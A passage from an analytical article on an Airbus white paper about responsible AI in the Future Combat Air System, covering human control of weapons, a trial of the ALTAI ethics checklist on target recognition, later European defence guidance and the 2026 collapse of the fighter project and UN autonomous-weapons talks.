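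However, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow less rigour for a learned component merely because it sits inside a larger system. Redon rated hand-written rules above learned models for guarantees but below them for performance. By 2023, EASA was reporting that aviation's safety standards had pushed some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI.

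## The white paper on AI in the Future Combat Air System

*The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, a white paper about weapons by Azzano, Boria and colleagues, is the fullest text on AI ethics to carry Brunessaux's name. He signed it with eight other people at Airbus Defence and Space. The signatories describe themselves as engineers who organised the work on their own initiative and wrote from their own experience. The public version is abridged from a much longer paper. The names are in alphabetical order, so Brunessaux's third place does not show how much he wrote. He is the most likely person to have brought ALTAI to the group, though nothing in the text confirms this. The signatories mention that the AI HLEG had one representative from Airbus, but not that he signed the paper.

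The paper has no date. It must be later than July 2020, because it refers to the final version of ALTAI. The FCAS Forum's slides presenting it, *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS*, are dated April 2021, so it existed by then. The bibliography of the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) dates the paper to 2024, which cannot be right because the slides are earlier.

### FCAS and its forum

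France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017 to replace the French Rafale and the Eurofighter, and Spain later joined them. They planned a new fighter that would fly with drones and share data with them over a secure network, the "combat cloud", which would also connect ships, ground forces and satellites. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026), a Reuters report, gives the cost as €100 billion. Dassault Aviation was the main company on the French side, and Airbus represented Germany and Spain.

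The ethical debate about FCAS began in 2019, when the two countries started a joint concept study. Airbus set up a forum for it with FKIE, a German Fraunhofer institute for communication and information processing. The German defence and foreign ministries take part, as do academics, non-governmental organisations and the church. The forum aims for "ethics by design", which means that engineers should turn ethical demands into technical requirements and tie them to the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how soldiers may use force.

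Azzano and colleagues therefore ask how the ethical and legal implications of military AI will change the way engineers build FCAS, not whether anyone should build it. For example, the law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Engineers could turn this into a limit on how often a program may misclassify a bus as a missile launcher, and a rule about what the operator sees when the program's confidence is low. The white paper does not set such limits.

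### Who decides, and at which points

The white paper distinguishes three levels of human control, the first two of which also appear in the AI HLEG's guidelines. If a drone finds a vehicle that looks like a missile launcher, a person in the loop decides whether to attack, while a person on the loop watches and can stop the system. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Azzano and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean a high degree of automation, not self-government, as a philosopher would.

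They selected eight uses of AI in FCAS as representative. Three of them seemed relatively uncritical:

- reducing the cost of production, maintenance and logistics
- training operators
- detecting intruders and anomalies in computer networks

The other five are closer to combat:

- planning missions, and replanning them in flight
- detecting, recognising and identifying targets
- assembling a digital picture of the tactical situation
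- guiding and controlling swarms of aircraft
- assessing threats and aiming weapons

The signatories write that some of these uses could become critical if people misuse them or put too few limits on them. But they refuse to sort the uses strictly into acceptable and unacceptable, because the uses depend on each other in design and operation.

In the launcher example, the detection software labels the vehicle, and the label enters the digital picture. The planning software can read that picture without a person in between, and sends a second drone towards the vehicle. The aiming software then works out a shot. The operator now faces a strike that is ready to go and rests on a label no one has checked, even though none of these programs decided to attack.

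Even an uncritical use of AI can become critical if the software is given more to do. Azzano and colleagues have in mind cyber software that detects attacks. The European Defence Agency's working group, in its annex of use cases, considered software that also counterattacks, and warned that it could damage power plants or life-support systems belonging to people uninvolved in the attack.

The argument is sound for components, but it doesn't rule out prohibitions on the system as a whole. A rule that a person must approve the target before any weapon leaves an aircraft would not require anyone to sort the eight uses. The signatories seem to accept this in principle. They write that engineers will have to translate "red lines" into technical requirements, though they draw none themselves. By Metzinger's account, industry members had pushed that term out of the AI HLEG's guidelines.

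Instead, they mainly demand meaningful human control, enough for people to be accountable for a weapon's use. They want engineers to define this control and build it in at "cardinal design points", with a human either in or on the loop. They do not list these points, though releasing a weapon is surely one.

The phrase "either in or on" the loop understates the difference between the two. In a hypothetical case, one operator supervises six drones that each find a target every minute, and checking a target properly takes 30 seconds. The operator can check only two of the six targets each minute. The other four attacks wait if the operator is in the loop, but go ahead unchecked if the operator is on the loop.

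A broken data link has a similar effect. A person supervising a drone by radio is on the loop only while the radio works, so the engineers have to decide in advance whether the drone holds its fire when the link fails. Azzano and colleagues list the loss of the link among the unresolved issues.

### Caution now and more autonomy later

That item belongs to one of six open problems, which covers the roles of unmanned aircraft, how people are to control them, unexpected targets, and the recovery of armed drones. Two other problems are that bias is hard to reduce and that fairly traditional espionage and deception can mislead even high-performing algorithms. Two more are that politicians may give AI-generated analyses too much authority and that complex systems may predict events by a logic nobody can follow.

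The sixth problem is escalation. If both sides decide faster, each may strike sooner for fear of losing its chance to act. This is the most awkward problem on the list because, as Azzano and colleagues report, the customers expect AI in FCAS to deliver faster decisions, along with better information and better protection for their own forces and civilians. More accurate software would not remove the problem, and might make it worse by giving commanders more confidence in quick decisions.

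The signatories expected the debate on lethal autonomous weapons to last another decade or more before any binding international rules came into force. They therefore concluded that a "conservative attitude" to autonomy in weapons is mandatory, and that engineers should keep to the safety and reliability principles of aviation. A manufacturer could instead have concluded that whatever the law does not yet forbid is allowed. Aviation's principles cover only part of the problem, however, because they deal with equipment failure, and a weapon that works perfectly can still kill the wrong people if someone gives it the wrong target.

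The same engineers also forecast that their eight uses of AI will "almost inevitably" converge towards more autonomy in the system's sub-functions. To reconcile this with caution, they propose a "European way", in which an informed and accountable human operator controls the system as a whole.

This works only if the operator has some way to check the sub-functions. Suppose software handles detection, identification and threat assessment, and the operator sees a red symbol with the words "launcher, 94%". She can approve or refuse, and she is accountable for the result, but everything she knows about the target comes from the software she is supposed to control. Redon raised the same difficulty about two models trained on the same data, where the second check adds little if it shares the errors of the first. The operator would need the original camera image or a different sensor, and enough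 time to look. The white paper requires means of control that are meaningful "to the required and specified level", but leaves others to specify that level.

The signatories are hesitant about a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which they consider impossible to define unambiguously and therefore hard to prohibit. Yet they also quote the 2018 German coalition agreement, whose parties wanted a worldwide ban on weapons beyond human control. Autonomous weapons are indeed hard to define, since even a missile that picks its target in the last seconds of flight has some autonomy. But a treaty could regulate the human decision without defining every machine, and the signatories propose roughly this approach for FCAS.

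### The trial of ALTAI on target recognition

The group tested whether civilian ethics tools help with such questions by applying ALTAI, the AI HLEG's self-assessment questionnaire, to the detection, recognition and identification of targets. This was a more demanding test than maintenance software would have been, and much more informative. The group used only the chapters on transparency and accountability. It found about 90% of the questions "totally applicable" and wrote comments and recommendations on each one. The public version omits these comments and recommendations, as well as the number of questions.

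The result appears in the executive summary as "full applicability of ALTAI", which the trial does not support. About a tenth of the questions in the two chapters tested did not fully apply, and the group left out five of the seven requirements: human oversight, robustness, privacy, fairness, and the effects on society and the environment.

The paper's main demand is for human oversight, and robustness covers deception, which the group lists as an open problem. The 90% figure cannot be extended to the missing chapters, which may fit less well. Questions about bias in the training data matter a great deal for recognising a launcher, but whether people with disabilities can use a product has little relevance.

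A team can also mark a question as applicable without having a good answer to it. Accountability, for example, includes redress for people whom a system harms. The question of redress plainly applies to a program that picks out targets, because it may one day pick out a bus full of civilians, but the team may have nothing to offer the victims' families.

The figure is the share of ALTAI's questions that suit a targeting system. It does not measure how many of the questions a team should ask about such a system are in ALTAI. In the terms of the VIRTUOSO evaluation, it resembles precision, and recall is unknown. The AI HLEG wrote the list mainly with civilian products in mind, so a team could answer every question without considering how the software recognises a soldier who is surrendering, or whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military aim.

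Elsewhere in the paper, the signatories are more careful. They call the work an initial assessment, propose assessing the other five requirements later, and write that deciding whether to extend or tailor ALTAI for defence needs "a much more detailed analysis". They also recommend that the engineers responsible for target recognition repeat the exercise themselves, and offer to help them interpret the questions. With these caveats, the trial supports the modest claim that two chapters of a civilian checklist raise relevant questions about a military function.

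The signatories present Airbus's position as an advantage because the company engineers the system and so has direct influence over its technical parameters. But Airbus also has a commercial interest in the system going ahead. Metzinger accused industry in general of "ethics washing", or cultivating ethical debate to put off regulation, and a forum that a manufacturer helped to found is obviously open to the same charge. In the forum's favour, ministries and outside organisations take part, and the white paper discusses problems that promotional material would omit. A function that Airbus dropped or redesigned because of the forum would be stronger evidence against the charge, but the white paper, written at an early stage, gives no such example.

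Later discussions got closer to the engineering. According to the *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting*, from the FCAS Forum, participants heard about progress on an "ethical AI demonstrator" and discussed the need for military doctrines that preserve human control over AI-based systems. One view in the minutes is that responsible systems are possible if people are properly prepared and willing to endure unavoidable errors. In targeting, however, errors often harm people who never agreed to endure them.

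### A defence version of ALTAI and the 2025 white paper

Bruno Carron, one of the nine signatories, presented the paper to AfIA in June 2021. In his slides, *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (Carron, 2021), he quoted Dirk Hoke, then head of Airbus Defence and Space, who promised that the company would consider the social, ethical and legal questions FCAS raised.

AI4DEF, a project with EU defence funding, set out to show the benefits of AI for situation awareness, decision-making and planning. According to the European Defence Agency, which helps EU member states cooperate on defence, the project's approach to trustworthiness includes a version of ALTAI specialised for defence. The agency does not say which questions the project changed or added, so it is hard to tell whether this version fills the gaps that the FCAS trial left.

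A group from industry, research and defence ministries wrote the agency's own white paper of May 2025. It has 16 authors, including Carron and Fateh Kaakai, the co-chair of WG-114. Alexis De Cacqueray, another signatory of the FCAS paper, is one of 16 further contributors. Brunessaux is on neither list, but that is not evidence that he disagreed with the text.

The agency's group cites the FCAS paper and credits the forum with starting to adapt ALTAI for defence. It calls this a step in the right direction, but wants the work to go beyond the rules of engagement and cover a system's whole life cycle.

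Azzano and colleagues took a civilian list and checked how much of it applies to military AI. The agency's group instead stresses how defence differs, including secrecy, the need for speed, and alliances whose members have different laws. It argues that rules on transparency, accountability and fairness have to be balanced against these needs.

The FCAS group tried two chapters, transparency and accountability. A high rate of applicable questions therefore hides the main difficulty, which is that a question about openness may apply even when secrecy prevents the company from answering it in public. An enemy who knew when a detector fails could exploit it. That justifies keeping the error rates from the enemy but not from an inspector with a security clearance, so balancing openness and secrecy need not rule out checks by people outside the company.

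The agency's group proposes to build certification on civilian rules. An aircraft that flies both civilian and military missions usually gets its civil certificate first, and a national military authority then adds its own. The group wants to add new military rules for AI to the civil framework, and manufacturers would also have to show that the system performs its mission. For example, a transport aircraft's runway detector might pass the civil tests on paved, well-marked runways and then need separate evidence that it works on a dirt strip in smoke. This proposal is more specific than the FCAS group's appeal to aviation principles, but the military rules do not exist yet. EICACS, another EU-funded project, is supposed to produce guidelines that could contribute to them.

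The European Defence Agency's group is in one respect more permissive about human control than Azzano and colleagues, who wanted a human in or on the loop at every cardinal point. In the agency's use case on the subject, a drone operator deploys an autonomous weapon and can hand control over to it. The group wants the operator to know when she has done so, and whether the weapon is likely to continue, choose a new target, hover or abort if the connection fails. It even sees a fully autonomous mode as a possible safeguard, because the operator could order the weapon never to fire on people in a given area. That safeguard depends on the weapon recognising people reliably, including those inside the buildings it attacks.

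### FCAS and the UN talks in November 2026

In June 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron gave up on the joint fighter at the centre of the white paper, after long disputes between Airbus and Dassault. A German official told AFP that the "actual core of FCAS", the network linking aircraft and drones, would continue as a European system (Space War, *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan*). According to Rinke, the remaining parts might keep the FCAS name. Sprenger (2026) noted in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* that the existing contracts were due to end in 2026.

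Within days, Airbus and seven other companies announced an alliance to build a fighter, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. But the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has ruled out a purely German aircraft. Linnemann reports in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (2026) that Pistorius wants to choose a direction by the end of March 2027. Germany could join GCAP, the British, Italian and Japanese programme, or start a new European project, possibly with the Swedish company Saab.

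Much of the white paper still applies without the fighter, because most of its eight uses of AI involve the network and the drones. Keeping humans in control may even become harder. Merz has asked whether Germany still needs a crewed fighter of this kind, and without a pilot nearby, human control would depend more on data links.

The forecast of a long wait for binding rules has held up so far. On 21 November 2026 the 128 states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years working on an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, leaving open whether it will be binding. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol, but the convention works by consensus. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the text still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions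 and restrictions" at about two in the morning. Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and pointed out that armies already use AI in targeting. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the talks will now run until 2028.

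Existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, but the EU's AI Act does not cover purely military systems. For now, it is therefore largely up to governments and manufacturers whether to adopt the conservative attitude that Brunessaux and his colleagues called mandatory. Løvold argues that states wanting binding rules will have to seek them outside the convention.
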